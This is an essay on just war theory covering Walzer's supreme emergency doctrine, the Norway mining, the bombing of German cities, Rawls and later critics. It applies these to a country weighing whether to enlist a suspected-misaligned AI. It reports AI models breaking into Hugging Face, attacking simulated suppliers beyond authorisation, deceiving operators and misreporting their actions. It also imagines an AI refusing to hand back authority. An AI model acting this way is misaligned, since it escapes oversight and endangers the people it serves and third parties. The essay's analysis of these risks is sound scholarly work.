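# Supreme emergency, the lesser evil and accepting help from a dangerous AI

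## Just war rules and the idea of enlisting a dangerous AI

Just war theory is the tradition of moral thought about when a political community may go to war and how it may fight. A political community is a people with a shared life and self-government, usually a state. Many realists think moral argument has no place in war, and pacifists think it rules war out. Just war theorists think some wars can be justified but all wars should be limited. The most important limits protect people who take no part in the fighting.

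Some just-war theorists accept an exception to the rules of war. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) argued that a community facing imminent destruction, which he called a supreme emergency, may do things the rules forbid for as long as the danger lasts. Philosophers have debated the idea ever since, mostly in relation to the bombing of cities. The same reasoning could tempt a government that is about to lose a war to enlist an AI system that might save it but that it has good reason to distrust. No philosopher seems to have published a treatment of exactly that case, so the arguments have to come from similar ones. They start from the ordinary rules, because judging an exception requires knowing which rules it sets aside.

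### When a community may fight

Philosophers use the Latin label *jus ad bellum* for the morality of going to war and *jus in bello* for the morality of conduct within it. Seth Lazar, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, gives the six conditions that a war traditionally has to meet:

- Just cause: the war answers the right kind of wrong, such as an invasion.
- Legitimate authority: the body waging the war has the standing to do so, as a government does and a private company does not.
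- Right intention: that body is really pursuing the just cause and has not picked it as a pretext.
- Reasonable prospects of success.
- Proportionality: the good the war does outweighs the harm, after weighting both morally.
- Last resort: no less harmful course would achieve the same end.

Thomas Hurka stresses in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) that just war theory is not consequentialist, so it does not count an act as right whenever it has the best results. A war that left the world better off overall would still be wrong if it lacked a just cause. Lazar thinks that, of the conditions, only proportionality and last resort (necessity under another name) are strictly required, because a war that fails all the others might still be the least awful option open to a community.

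The two positions are closer than they sound. Lazar does more than total the deaths on each side; he gives a harm more weight when the agent intends it or is directly responsible for it. Still, his reading matters a good deal to a community close to defeat. If being the least bad option can make up for failing the other conditions, then ordinary just war theory already contains a kind of emergency reasoning, even without Walzer's argument.

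### How a community may fight

Non-combatant immunity, the central rule of conduct, forbids deliberate attacks on people who take no part in the fighting. An air force may bomb an ammunition dump, but it may not bomb a residential district to break the residents' morale. Lazar's entry adds "except in supreme emergencies" to the rule, and Walzer and his critics dispute whether that exception belongs there.

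Proportionality applies to harm that fighters foresee but do not intend. An army that destroys a crowded apartment block to kill one sniper breaks this rule, even if it does not mean to harm the residents. Necessity requires the least harmful means that will achieve the aim. Lazar gives an example involving private individuals, in which I may not kill an attacker if I can stop her by knocking her out.

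A commander judges proportionality by comparing an act with what would happen if the enemy's threat ran its course. She judges necessity by comparing the act with every other option that might avert or reduce the threat. Because she has to do this before she knows how things will turn out, Lazar suggests, as the most obvious method, working with expected harms, which means multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Let T be the expected harm if nobody acts, T(O) the expected harm the enemy would still do after option O, and H(O) the expected harm that O itself causes. Option O is proportionate when H(O) is smaller than T − T(O), and necessary when no other option comes out better by the same calculation. Lazar warns that this method hides problems that philosophers have barely worked on. He does discuss partiality. Many people think a community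 may give extra weight to its own members, which disadvantages outsiders who share the risk.

The doctrine of double effect explains why the rules treat intended and unintended killing so differently. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be impermissible. The standard example compares a bomber who kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve with one who hits a military target, foreseeing that the blast will kill the same number of civilians nearby. Most people judge that only the second attack could be permissible.

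The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas on self-defence and sets out a version with four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good one comes about.
4. The agent has a reason grave enough to justify putting up with the bad effect.

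Walzer also argued that regret is not enough, and that people who foresee that they will harm bystanders must accept extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm. For example, a pilot may have to fly lower, within range of enemy guns, to aim better.

Some critics of the doctrine say it is often unclear whether a harm is part of the agent's means or only very closely connected to them. Others say the fourth condition is so vague that judgments actually rest entirely on unstated principles about particular kinds of harm. Lazar accepts that intentions matter and that, other things equal, killing on purpose is worse than killing as a side effect. But he denies that the difference is big enough to justify a near-absolute ban on the first and a broad permission for the second. He would still keep the strict rule for soldiers, because they need something they can apply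 in combat. This is a sensible defence of having the rule, but breaking it might still be right in a particular disaster.

### Misaligned AI, known and suspected

A misaligned AI pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such systems range from ones that work steadily to take power from the people who run them to ones that ignore their limits because doing so helps them finish a task. A misaligned AI can therefore do a lot of damage without being hostile to anyone.

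A government that knows its AI is hostile, say because it has caught the system passing plans to the enemy, is in roughly the position of a general who has discovered a double agent. It can expect betrayal, and the only question left is whether it can get some use out of the system first. The harder and more likely case is a suspected-misaligned AI, one whose conduct gives real but inconclusive evidence of misalignment. Here the government faces a gamble with unknown odds.

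Events in 2026 support such suspicion. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for storing and sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". In late September, OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model also deceived more than its predecessor and at times misreported what it had and had not done.

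Evidence like this is hard to interpret. In its technical report on the July break-in, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI called the models' actions an unintended "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the evaluations. If that is right, the agents were only trying to do well on a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs the model reasoned that an action was out of bounds and went ahead anyway. But the institute cautioned, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports, that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have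 influenced some of its behaviour. A cautious official would take these results seriously, but she could not honestly tell her minister that they establish what the system would do with real power in a real war.

### Enlisting an AI and using a weapon

Enlisting an AI system means giving it access, authority or resources in return for its help against a human rival. This can happen without any bargaining, and the system may be given only the wide permissions it needs to do the job.

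An ordinary weapon has no ends of its own. If a shell lands in the wrong place, the cause is bad aim, bad information or a faulty fuse. Some weapons are hard to control, such as poison gas, which can blow back over the troops who release it, but the wind does not respond to the precautions people take against it. A capable AI can respond to precautions. If it has ends its operators would reject, it may behave well only while they are watching. It also chooses its own steps, often faster than anyone can check them, and a government may find it difficult to take back the authority it handed over. Using such an AI is more like hiring a mercenary company than firing a gun, though a government usually has some idea what mercenaries want and may know less about what the AI wants.

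The difference between using an AI and enlisting it is a matter of degree. It depends on how much control the humans have handed over, and how much they could regain if their suspicions about the AI proved correct. An army that has an AI sort satellite photographs, with analysts checking the results, is using a tool. If the army gives the same system standing permission to enter networks and act there without approval for each step, it has enlisted the system.

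### Country A's choice

One invented case is enough to test the arguments. Country A is losing a war to country B. In the territory B has taken, its forces have massacred some of the inhabitants and deported others, and A's leaders have strong reason to expect the same for the rest of the country within weeks. A has an AI system that could disable B's command network, the computers and communication links B's generals use to direct their forces. To do this, the system needs wide authority over A's own military networks and freedom to act beyond them without asking first. In tests, A's engineers have caught it deceiving its operators about what it had done, and they disagree about why it did so.

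The story includes massacres because few just-war theorists, whether traditionalist or revisionist, would deny that A may fight to stop mass murder. Traditionalists broadly follow Walzer and the existing laws of war, while revisionists, led by Jeff McMahan, reject much of the moral case for those laws. *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar 2017) describes a dispute centred on Walzer's principles of conduct, including his claim that soldiers who obey the rules fight permissibly whatever their side's aims. Revisionists also question whether a state may kill simply to defend its sovereignty.

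A's plan also does not look like the crimes that the supreme emergency debate usually concerns. B's command network is a military target, and A would not be deliberately attacking civilians. If something is wrong with the plan, it is the risk that the AI, once it has the authority, will use it for its own ends, at the expense of A's citizens and of third parties such as neutral neighbours and future generations. A has to fear loss of control, which the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, according to Hindustan Times, describes as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

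To see how such a risk affects the weighing, suppose that defeat would do 100 units of harm and that the AI's help would cut the chance of defeat from 90 per cent to 30. Accepting the help would then reduce the expected harm by 60 units. Suppose also that losing control of the AI would do 10,000 units of harm, because the damage would reach far beyond A. A 0.6 per cent chance of losing control would then be enough to cancel the benefit, and nobody in A can say whether the true chance is above or below that figure. If the estimated harm from losing control were much smaller, the same calculation would strongly favour accepting.

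Necessity would also require A to consider giving the AI narrower permissions, getting help from allies, and surrendering on terms, if B's record left any reason to trust those terms. Repairing the AI first would be better than any of these, but A could hardly count on doing it in weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

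Double effect seems at first to favour A, whose leaders would foresee the danger without intending it, much like the pilot who bombs the military target. Walzer's extra demand would then require them to restrict the system as tightly as they could, even if that slowed the attack and more of their own soldiers died. But the doctrine handles risk less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect discusses a surgeon who operates on a dying patient. She deliberately exposes him to a risk of death on the table because it is smaller than the risk he already faces, so the risk can't be justified as a side effect. A's own citizens are somewhat like the patient, since the gamble might save them, but people in a neutral country were in no danger from B, and A would be exposing them to a new danger to save itself.

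If A may accept the AI's help at all, the justification must probably be that doing so prevents an evil great enough to override the claims of the people A endangers, who have done nothing to lose those claims. Lazar (2016), in *Notes to War*, observes that philosophers have recently given such lesser-evil justifications a larger place in just war theory. The condition of legitimate authority would normally leave the decision to A's government, which also has the most to gain from believing that its emergency excuses the risk. We therefore need to settle who decides as well as whether A may accept the help.

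## Walzer's supreme emergency doctrine and the bombing of German cities

Walzer, an American political theorist, wrote *Just and Unjust Wars* out of his reflections on the Vietnam War. He spends most of the book defending the rules of war against people who want to relax them. Even in cases others call extreme, he denies that an army may trap civilians in a besieged city or take reprisals against innocent people. He introduces the supreme emergency exemption late in the book, after rejecting the other ways to resolve a conflict between winning and fighting justly.

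### Between the sliding scale and an absolute ban

In 638 BC the Duke of Sung waited for a larger army to cross a river and form its lines before he would fight it. He lost the battle, and Mao Zedong later mocked his "asinine ethics". Walzer has some sympathy with Mao, since a code of warrior honour matters less than a just cause. But he treats non-combatant immunity differently, because it protects the right of ordinary people not to be killed, which they hold against just and unjust armies alike. He also grants that a defeat can end a community's existence, and that leaders facing such a defeat have to think about what losing would mean.

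Walzer sees four ways to deal with the conflict between winning a just war and following the rules of war. A community can set the rules aside whenever they get in the way. It can relax them by degrees as its cause becomes more just, which he calls the sliding scale. It can follow them whatever happens. Walzer defends the fourth, which is to follow the rules until a catastrophe is imminent and then override them.

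Walzer objects to the sliding scale, though it seems odd that people defending a decent country should have no more latitude than its attackers. His practical objection is that nobody can say how much extra latitude a given degree of justice should allow, and soldiers who merely believe their cause is just would claim the extra latitude too. He also argues that if my just cause gives me a new right to endanger a bystander, she must have lost some of her right to safety, and he cannot see how the justice of my cause could take it from her.

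Walzer calls an absolute ban a hard line to take in the modern age, when an aggressor can threaten the lives and liberties of everyone in a country. He thinks most people do not find it plausible that we should do justice even if the heavens fall. His own maxim is "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall". When they are about to fall, only usefulness and proportionality limit what a community may do, so he calls the view a "utilitarianism of extremity". The international relations scholar Alex Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, objects that Walzer has accepted the utilitarianism he rejects everywhere else. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer, arguing that the exemption is narrow and fits the value he places on political community.

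Walzer insists that overriding a right differs from eroding it. On the sliding scale, the victim's right has already weakened by the time the army acts. Walzer holds that the right keeps its full force even as the army violates it, so the leader who gives the order must accept the guilt. The two views also differ on when country A may take risks with its AI. On the sliding scale, A could have started on the first day of the war, simply because B was the aggressor. Walzer would make A wait until disaster was close, and the neutral people it endangered would keep their full right to object.

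### Norway and the origin of the phrase

Writers often trace the phrase "supreme emergency" to Winston Churchill's first broadcast as British prime minister, on 19 May 1940. He had used it five months earlier, as the minister in charge of the navy, in a printed note on Norway's iron-ore traffic with Germany, which the Churchill Archives Centre dates to 16 December 1939. The broadcast was about the coming battle for Britain, and in it he promised drastic steps to draw every effort from the British people. Walzer's doctrine descends from the earlier note, because there Churchill was arguing that Britain should break the law.

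Germany depended heavily on iron ore from northern Sweden. When the Baltic froze in winter, the ore went by rail to Narvik in neutral Norway, and German ships carried it down the coast inside Norwegian waters, where the British navy could not legally intercept them. Churchill wanted to lay mines in those waters to force the ships out to sea. He wrote to his colleagues that Britain was fighting for the freedom of small countries and could therefore temporarily suspend some of the laws it hoped to restore. The letter of the law, he said, "must not in supreme emergency obstruct" the people charged with enforcing it.

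Walzer separates two arguments in Churchill's note. One is the sliding-scale argument that Norway's neutral rights must give way because Britain's cause is just. The laws of neutrality exist mainly to save the lives of neutral citizens, though Churchill wrote as if the Germans were the ones they protected. The Norwegians had attacked nobody. Perhaps they should have joined the fight against Hitler, and Walzer thinks Churchill was entirely justified in urging them to. But that choice was Norway's to make, and Britain could not suspend Norwegian rights "for a space", as Churchill put it, if Norwegians died as a result.

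The other argument appeals to the emergency alone. Walzer accepts that a real emergency can override even a neutral's rights, but only if breaking the rule is necessary to avoid defeat and avoiding defeat is morally necessary. He contrasts Churchill with the German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who told his parliament in August 1914 that Germany had invaded neutral Belgium because "necessity knows no law". Bethmann Hollweg's claim fails both conditions, since Germany had other ways to defend its territory and neither its independence nor its people's lives were at stake. Churchill's claim meets the moral condition, because a Nazi victory would have been disastrous for the world.

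Churchill's argument for mining Norwegian waters fails at the strategic level. When he wrote his note, the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle. British leaders had full confidence in their navy and were trying to win faster. Some people close to the decision doubted that mining would do even that. In *Cablegram 27*, Bruce (1940), Australia's high commissioner in London, told his prime minister that losing the Narvik route was "probably not really serious to Germany", and that Norway might feel compelled to resist by force. Walzer points out that Hitler himself feared losing the ore, so the British estimates were at least honest. The navy laid the mines on 8 April 1940. German troops invaded Norway the next day, a response Churchill had expected and hoped for, though not so soon. Germany kept its ore, and the Norwegians spent the rest of the war under occupation.

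The Norwegian case resembles country A's choice more closely than the bombing of cities does. The British did not set out to kill Norwegians, but they exposed a neutral people to a danger those people had not accepted. The harm came through someone else's decisions, much as it would if A's AI turned on A's neighbours. Walzer's account could allow A to override its neighbours' rights at the last moment, but it does not support the claim that B's wickedness has cancelled those rights, or that the neighbours owe it to A to bear the risk because they would be next.

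### The two conditions

For Walzer, a supreme emergency requires a danger that is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". A serious but distant danger does not qualify, and neither does the imminent threat of an ordinary defeat.

Walzer requires the danger to be of a certain kind as well as close, because closeness is easy to claim. Stanley Baldwin, several times prime minister, wrote in 1932 that no treaty against bombing would hold, since a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has. Walzer thinks this is wrong about individuals, who often accept the risk of death rather than strike at the innocent, and whom we tell that it is their duty to do so. He also objects to treating a country facing defeat like a man facing death, because defeat can mean anything from losing a border province or paying an indemnity to the exile or murder of millions. In any of these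 cases, leaders may feel that their backs are to the wall.

Walzer therefore wants a standard that does not depend on what people at war say about their enemies, and he uses Nazism. He calls it an ultimate threat to everything decent in life, and thinks nobody could have calculated the consequences of its victory. Other threats of the same kind also count. Country A, facing massacre and deportation within weeks, has a much better claim to be in a supreme emergency than a country about to lose a province, though its leaders would have to show that B really intends the same for everyone.

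Even when both conditions are met, Walzer does not permit attacks on the innocent while other means of fighting and winning remain. Bellamy treats this requirement as part of imminence, and believes leaders always have better alternatives. Other critics dispute the conditions themselves. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, also considers whether an enemy could invoke the same rule.

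Nazism threatened the whole of Europe, and Walzer asks whether a threat to one nation alone could also create a supreme emergency. He says yes, "though not without hesitation and worry". His reason is that leaders may sacrifice themselves, but not their countrymen, to uphold the moral law.

Walzer does not fully explain why a nation may kill innocent people to save itself in a supreme emergency, when a private person may not kill an innocent bystander to save her own life. He doubts that the difference lies in a nation's ability to save many people by killing fewer, because large nations would then have a wider licence than small ones. Instead, he says that we can live in a world where murderers sometimes kill individuals, but that a world where conquerors enslave or massacre whole peoples is literally unbearable. He admits that he may not be able to explain why communities have this larger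 prerogative without treating communal life as something transcendent, which he does not believe it is.

### The bombing of German cities, 1940 to 1945

In June 1940, British bomber crews had orders to identify and aim at particular targets. In November, after a German raid on Coventry, their commanders told them to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 their orders were to aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or factories. That year Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, wrote a minute that singled out working-class housing. He thought the bombers could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943 and so break its morale.

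British leaders gave several reasons for the change. Churchill spoke on the radio of making the Germans taste the miseries they had inflicted, and some historians say the public demanded it. But in a 1941 opinion poll that Walzer cites, about three-quarters of people in rural northern counties, which German bombers had barely touched, wanted reprisal raids, against 45 per cent in central London. As late as 1944, most Britons told pollsters they thought the air force was aiming only at military targets. Walzer rejects revenge as a justification anyway. He also rejects reprisal, partly because Churchill had no interest in getting both sides to stop.

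The military argument was stronger. After the fall of France, Britain had no army that could attack Germany, and bombers were its only offensive weapon. They could fly effectively only at night. The Butt Report, written by the civil servant D. M. Butt in August 1941, found that they were getting very poor results. Crews from about two-thirds of the aircraft sent out claimed to have attacked their target, and only a third of those aircraft had dropped their bombs within five miles of it. So roughly two in nine of all the aircraft sent had bombed within five miles of the target, an area of nearly 80 square miles.

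Many British officers had wanted to keep aiming at military targets and to treat civilian deaths as a side effect, as the doctrine of double effect allows. After the Butt Report, this position was hard to defend. If a crew aiming at a factory will almost certainly miss it and hit the houses around it, the destruction of the houses is the only result anyone can reasonably foresee. Britain could have held its bombers back or used them to support its ground troops, and some commanders pressed for that. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command from early 1942, resisted them because he believed that destroying cities, unlike using his aircraft against German armies, could stop Hitler.

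Walzer puts the German dead at some 300,000, most of them civilians, with another 780,000 seriously injured. He says the campaign set the precedent for the American firebombing of Japanese cities and then for the atomic bombs. He still considers the 1940 decision defensible. He describes it as a bet of a definite crime against an immeasurable evil. A leader in Churchill's position could never be sure the crime was necessary, even if Britain won. But Walzer thinks he had to make the bet if he had studied the case closely, taken the best advice, looked for alternatives and judged the danger without hysteria or self-interest.

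Bellamy notes that this conclusion relies on two simplifications, both of which Walzer acknowledges. It assumes that Britain stood alone in 1940, when Australia, Canada and India were all helping it, and that bombing cities was its only option, when it had others. Walzer calls his version of the case a "morally important fantasy". Philosophers can use an idealised case to show that an exemption could exist, but not that the real decision met the test.

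### When the exemption lapsed

Walzer limits the emergency to the period from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. Hitler's armies were winning everywhere for most of that time. By the end of that period, the Soviet Union and the United States were both in the war and German forces had suffered their first defeats. The Nazis were as evil as before, but their victory was no longer imminent, so one of the two conditions for a supreme emergency no longer held.

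By these dates, the exemption cannot cover the raids that most people remember. British bombers started the Hamburg firestorm in July 1943. In February 1945, when Germany had almost lost, British and American aircraft burned the centre of Dresden and killed about 25,000 people. Walzer says that the great majority of German civilians killed in the city bombing died without moral justification, because the raids grew heaviest after the danger had passed. He gives no percentage, but the British could not have dropped nearly as many bombs in 1940 and 1941 as they did in the last two years of the war.

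Harris defended the later raids by saying that only destroying cities could end the war quickly. This differs from the argument available in 1940. A shorter war might save many lives, but Walzer allows calculations of lives saved to override the rules only when the alternative is a defeat likely to destroy the community. Almost any army in almost any war can claim that some atrocity would bring peace sooner. Walzer condemns the bombing of Japanese cities on the same ground, because the United States was winning and could have stopped short of a crushing victory.

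The timing also weakens Walzer's defence of the earlier raids. In 1940 and 1941, when the emergency was real, the bombers could hardly find their targets and had little chance of changing the course of the war. By the time they could destroy whole cities, the emergency was over. His defence therefore depends on how promising the bombing looked to leaders who had no better option, since the results give that defence little support. He reports that many experts believe the war might have ended sooner if the air force had concentrated on targets such as oil refineries.

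Walzer's time limit also assumes that a government can stop what the emergency permitted. The British government could have ended the city raids in 1942 with an order. It failed to, probably in part because Harris was committed to his own command and the public wanted to hear that Germany was suffering. Country A might win its war, decide that the emergency was over and find that its AI system would not give back the authority it had received. A permission that lasts only as long as the danger is much harder to apply to an act that may be irreversible.

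### "Emergency Ethics" and the claims of the unborn

Walzer returned to the question in "Emergency Ethics", a lecture he gave at the United States Air Force Academy in 1988 and reprinted in *Arguing About War* (2004). In 1977 he had left it uncertain why a community's survival should matter so much, and he wanted to give a better account.

Walzer borrows from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, the idea that a society is a partnership among the dead, the living and people not yet born. Members of a community inherit a way of life and expect to hand it on. The state is only their means of protecting it, so a threat to a government or a border is not a supreme emergency. An enemy who would end that way of life threatens more than the lives of the community's present members, because later generations could not carry it on. Walzer thinks no loss is greater, except the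 destruction of humanity.

Walzer argues that a government holds the community in trust and cannot put the community's life at risk while it has some means of avoiding the risk, even an immoral one. He expects leaders who use immoral means to carry the guilt, but he does not think the guilt is a reason to refuse.

This is the most favourable version of the argument for country A, because it turns a permission to accept help into something close to a duty. It also gives A's leaders a reason to hesitate. When Britain bombed German cities, the people who suffered were mostly Germans. If A enlists its AI and loses control of it, A's own community could be among the first to suffer, and a government that must protect people not yet born would have betrayed them by its own act. In the same lecture, Walzer allows leaders in an emergency to do whatever is militarily necessary only if it does not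 produce an even worse disaster. He was speaking to officers in the nuclear age, when a worse disaster was easy to imagine, but the limit is directly relevant to an AI that might escape everyone's control.

Burke's partnership may not be enough to justify Walzer's exception. Other peoples also have their dead and their unborn, including the people being bombed. If continuity is what matters, A's claim to its own future does not obviously entitle it to risk a neighbour's. Walzer can reply that leaders have special duties to their own people, but outsiders' rights usually limit such duties. For example, a father may put his own children first when he spends his money, but he may not take another family's money for them.

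### Rawls's narrower exemption

The American philosopher John Rawls defended the idea in his 1995 essay *50 Years After Hiroshima* and again in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his account of fair relations between societies. He says in the book that he does not depart from Walzer in any significant respect, but his version is stricter in several ways.

Rawls's principles for fighting a just war include respect for the human rights of enemy soldiers and civilians. Calculations about what will work must stay within those principles, and the only exception is the supreme emergency exemption. This exemption suspends civilians' strict protection from direct attack, but some prohibitions, such as the ban on torturing prisoners of war, remain in force.

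Rawls thinks the bombing of German cities was arguably justifiable while Britain was alone and had no other means of breaking Germany's superior power. That period began with the fall of France in June 1940 and lasted at least until the Soviet Union had beaten off the first German assault in 1941. He says it could be argued that the period extended to the autumn of 1942, or even to the German surrender at Stalingrad in February 1943. These possible end dates span more than a year, which shows how much judgment the imminence condition requires, even with the outcome known. He has no doubt that the bombing of Dresden came too late.

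Rawls gives two reasons why the world could not let Germany win. Nazism threatened incalculable moral and political evil for civilised life everywhere, and the future of constitutional democracy in Europe was at stake. To explain the evil of Nazism, he says that Hitler recognised no possibility of a political relationship with his enemies, meant to rule them by terror, and planned from the start to exterminate or enslave many of the Slavic peoples. Rawls thinks that Japan never posed such a threat to the United States, and that the United States owed the Japanese people an offer of negotiations before it burned their cities.

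Rawls extends the exemption beyond democracies to all "well-ordered" societies, including some undemocratic ones that respect human rights and consult their members. Walzer sets no such condition, so a harsh dictatorship whose people faced extermination could presumably claim the exemption. Rawls also seems to have in mind a threat to the whole society of peoples, while Walzer accepts, with hesitation, that a threat to a single people is enough. If B wanted only to destroy A, A's case would be fairly strong under Walzer but uncertain under Rawls, even if A were a model democracy.

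Rawls's demand for confidence matters just as much. He says Britain could have bombed civilians only if it was sure of doing substantial good, not for a doubtful marginal gain. The Butt Report's findings make it hard to believe that the raids of 1940 and 1941 passed this test, whatever Rawls says about the period. Country A might have better grounds for confidence in the military benefit if its engineers had good evidence that the AI could disable B's command network. But A would also need to be similarly confident that the AI would not go on to do something worse, and its engineers cannot agree on why it deceived them.

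Medina, in *The Incompatibility of Rawls's Justice as Fairness and His Just War Approach*, finds even this version too permissive because it treats innocent people only as means, which Rawls's own theory of justice forbids. Rawls knew that the Catholic doctrine of double effect rules out the exemption, since it forbids all intentional attacks on the innocent. He calls this position intelligible for a believer but thinks it conflicts with the duties of a statesman, who must be prepared to defend a democratic society in extreme cases. He also thinks that, except in special circumstances, a Quaker or anyone else whose faith forbids all war could not in good faith seek the highest offices, because voters expect a leader to be willing to fight a just war.

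Rawls also argues that citizens have to discuss the limits on war before it begins. He concedes that a clear statement of just war principles in the summer of 1945 would not have saved Hiroshima, because bombing civilians had by then become an accepted practice and nobody in power would have listened. Without that earlier discussion, he says, the principles become just more considerations to weigh, and arguments about what will work can justify too much, too quickly.

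## What makes an emergency supreme

Rawls wanted citizens to settle the limits on war before a war starts. For the supreme emergency exemption, they would have to agree how terrible and how close a danger must be, and how sure their leaders must be that breaking the rules would work when nothing else would. Walzer wrote a good deal about the danger but much less about proof that breaking the rules would work, and critics have attacked him on both. Nearly all of them were writing about the deliberate killing of civilians. Country A would instead be handing power to an AI suspected of being misaligned, so some of their objections don't apply to A, while others apply more strongly to A than they did to Britain.

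### How grave the danger must be

The victor in a war may annex the defeated country and otherwise leave its inhabitants alone. The victor may instead ban their language and close their schools, so that after two generations nobody lives as their grandparents did, without killing anyone. Or the victor may kill them all. Each of these defeats ends the country's independence. The question is whether the threat of losing independence is enough to make an emergency supreme, or whether the people's way of life or their lives must be threatened.

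Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, finds four accounts of supreme emergency in Walzer's writings. Sometimes Walzer describes a threat to morality itself, and sometimes an age of barbarism in which a conqueror exterminates or enslaves many peoples. He also counts the extermination or enslavement of one nation as a supreme emergency, and in places he speaks only of the survival and freedom of a political community.

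Primoratz cannot make sense of a threat to morality itself, because people go on reasoning morally in the worst conditions, as inmates and guards did even in Nazi and Soviet camps. He also rejects the loss of a state's independence as a supreme emergency, because it is too small a loss to justify killing civilians on a large scale and because some states are so bad that their end would be an improvement. He then drops enslavement, because the word can mean anything from ancient slavery to life under a communist government, and because enslaved people can still hope for freedom. He replaces it with ethnic cleansing, which Walzer never discusses and which destroys a people's common life by driving it off its land. Primoratz counts only extermination and ethnic cleansing as a "moral disaster", and he thinks nothing less could justify even considering a deliberate attack on civilians.

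The narrower test is an improvement because outsiders can check it against what an enemy has said and done. But Primoratz applies his reasons unevenly. He excludes enslavement because people can recover from it, yet exiled peoples sometimes go home. His reason for including expulsion is that it ends a community's continuity, but a victor might end that continuity just as thoroughly by banning the community's language. It would probably be more consistent to treat the threat to people's lives as the main reason an emergency is supreme, and to say that losing a homeland or a culture makes a massacre worse but is not enough on its own.

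Stephen Nathanson, another critic whom Primoratz discusses, doubts that a narrow test would hold in practice. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans felt that their civilisation was in danger and that any means of preventing more attacks would be right, although the threat came nowhere near extermination. Bin Laden's supporters, he suggests, probably saw the West much the same way. Nathanson would therefore make non-combatant immunity absolute. Primoratz replies that people can misapply any moral rule, and that slippery-slope arguments get weaker as the harm from keeping the rule grows. He imagines telling a people about to be exterminated that they must accept it, because breaking the rule would encourage others to break it for worse reasons. This is a good answer for people who really do face extermination, but it does less to address Nathanson's worry about the much larger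 number who would only believe they did.

In *Supreme Emergencies and the Continuum Problem* (2012), the Israeli philosopher Statman observes that emergencies differ by degree, so if a people facing massacre may do terrible things, a people facing something less terrible should be able to do somewhat less terrible things. A country about to lose a province could then claim a right to take a small gamble with a dangerous AI. Statman thinks this reasoning would undermine just war theory altogether. The best solution he can find is to treat the rules of war as a kind of contract, though he is not sure it works. The appeal is presumably that an agreement can draw a line somewhere on the continuum, and the line is useful simply because everyone keeps to it.

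*Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (Sandin 2009) points out that measuring gravity by the fate of communities also has an odd result. Suppose a small community can save itself only by killing a huge number of people, far more than would die if it perished. Some of the dead are its own members and some are in other countries, but they are spread so thinly that no other community is in danger of disappearing. If the end of a community is the greatest loss short of the end of humanity, as Walzer thinks, the act seems to be permissible. An AI that escaped A's control could easily do scattered harm like this, and A's leaders should not be able to discount it on the ground that every neighbouring nation would survive.

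### Who may claim the exemption

The philosopher C.A.J. Coady, in a 2004 article that Primoratz quotes, asks why states should have an exemption that other groups lack. Walzer condemns terrorism by non-state groups. He says it is unnecessary against a liberal democracy, because people have other ways to press their grievances, and bound to fail against a totalitarian state. But Nazi Germany was totalitarian, and Walzer defends Britain's early raids on its civilians. Coady points out that insurgents can sometimes claim to act for a political community, and that even a huge corporation on which many livelihoods depend might try to. The exemption is persuasive only while it is extremely rare, and he would rather give it to nobody than extend it to more groups.

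Walzer later conceded part of this in a remark he added to a reprinted essay. Non-state terrorism might be justifiable against a threat of genocide, he wrote, though he thinks no recent terrorists have faced one. Lund defends him against the charge that his treatment of states contradicts his attacks on terrorism, utilitarianism and realism. He argues that the exemption is consistent with Walzer's pluralism about the foundations of ethics and with his doubts that abstract philosophy can answer urgent political questions. Even if Lund is right that Walzer is consistent, the doctrine could still favour states for no good reason.

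Primoratz gives Coady a better answer by speaking of peoples instead of states. A stateless people, and an organisation fighting on its behalf, would then have the same claim as a recognised government. He thinks corporations and individuals are in a different position, partly because a people provides the setting for its members' whole lives and connects them with a common past and future. On this view a guerrilla movement could consider enlisting an AI to save its people from extermination. An AI company about to lose its business to a competitor could not, and neither could a faction losing a civil war if its supporters would be safe under the winners.

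A rule that any threatened people may use is also open to one's enemies. Bellamy gives the example of the Serbs in Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s, who could have argued that defeat would bring massacre and expulsion and that they therefore had to override the rights of Bosnians and Kosovars. He does not find this argument very plausible, but he thinks Walzer's doctrine leaves room for it. Defenders could reply that only the just side in a war may use the exemption. This excludes aggressors in theory, but they seldom admit to being aggressors. The restriction would also leave the aggressor's children, who did not start the war, without the exemption's protection if the war turned and the other side began to massacre them.

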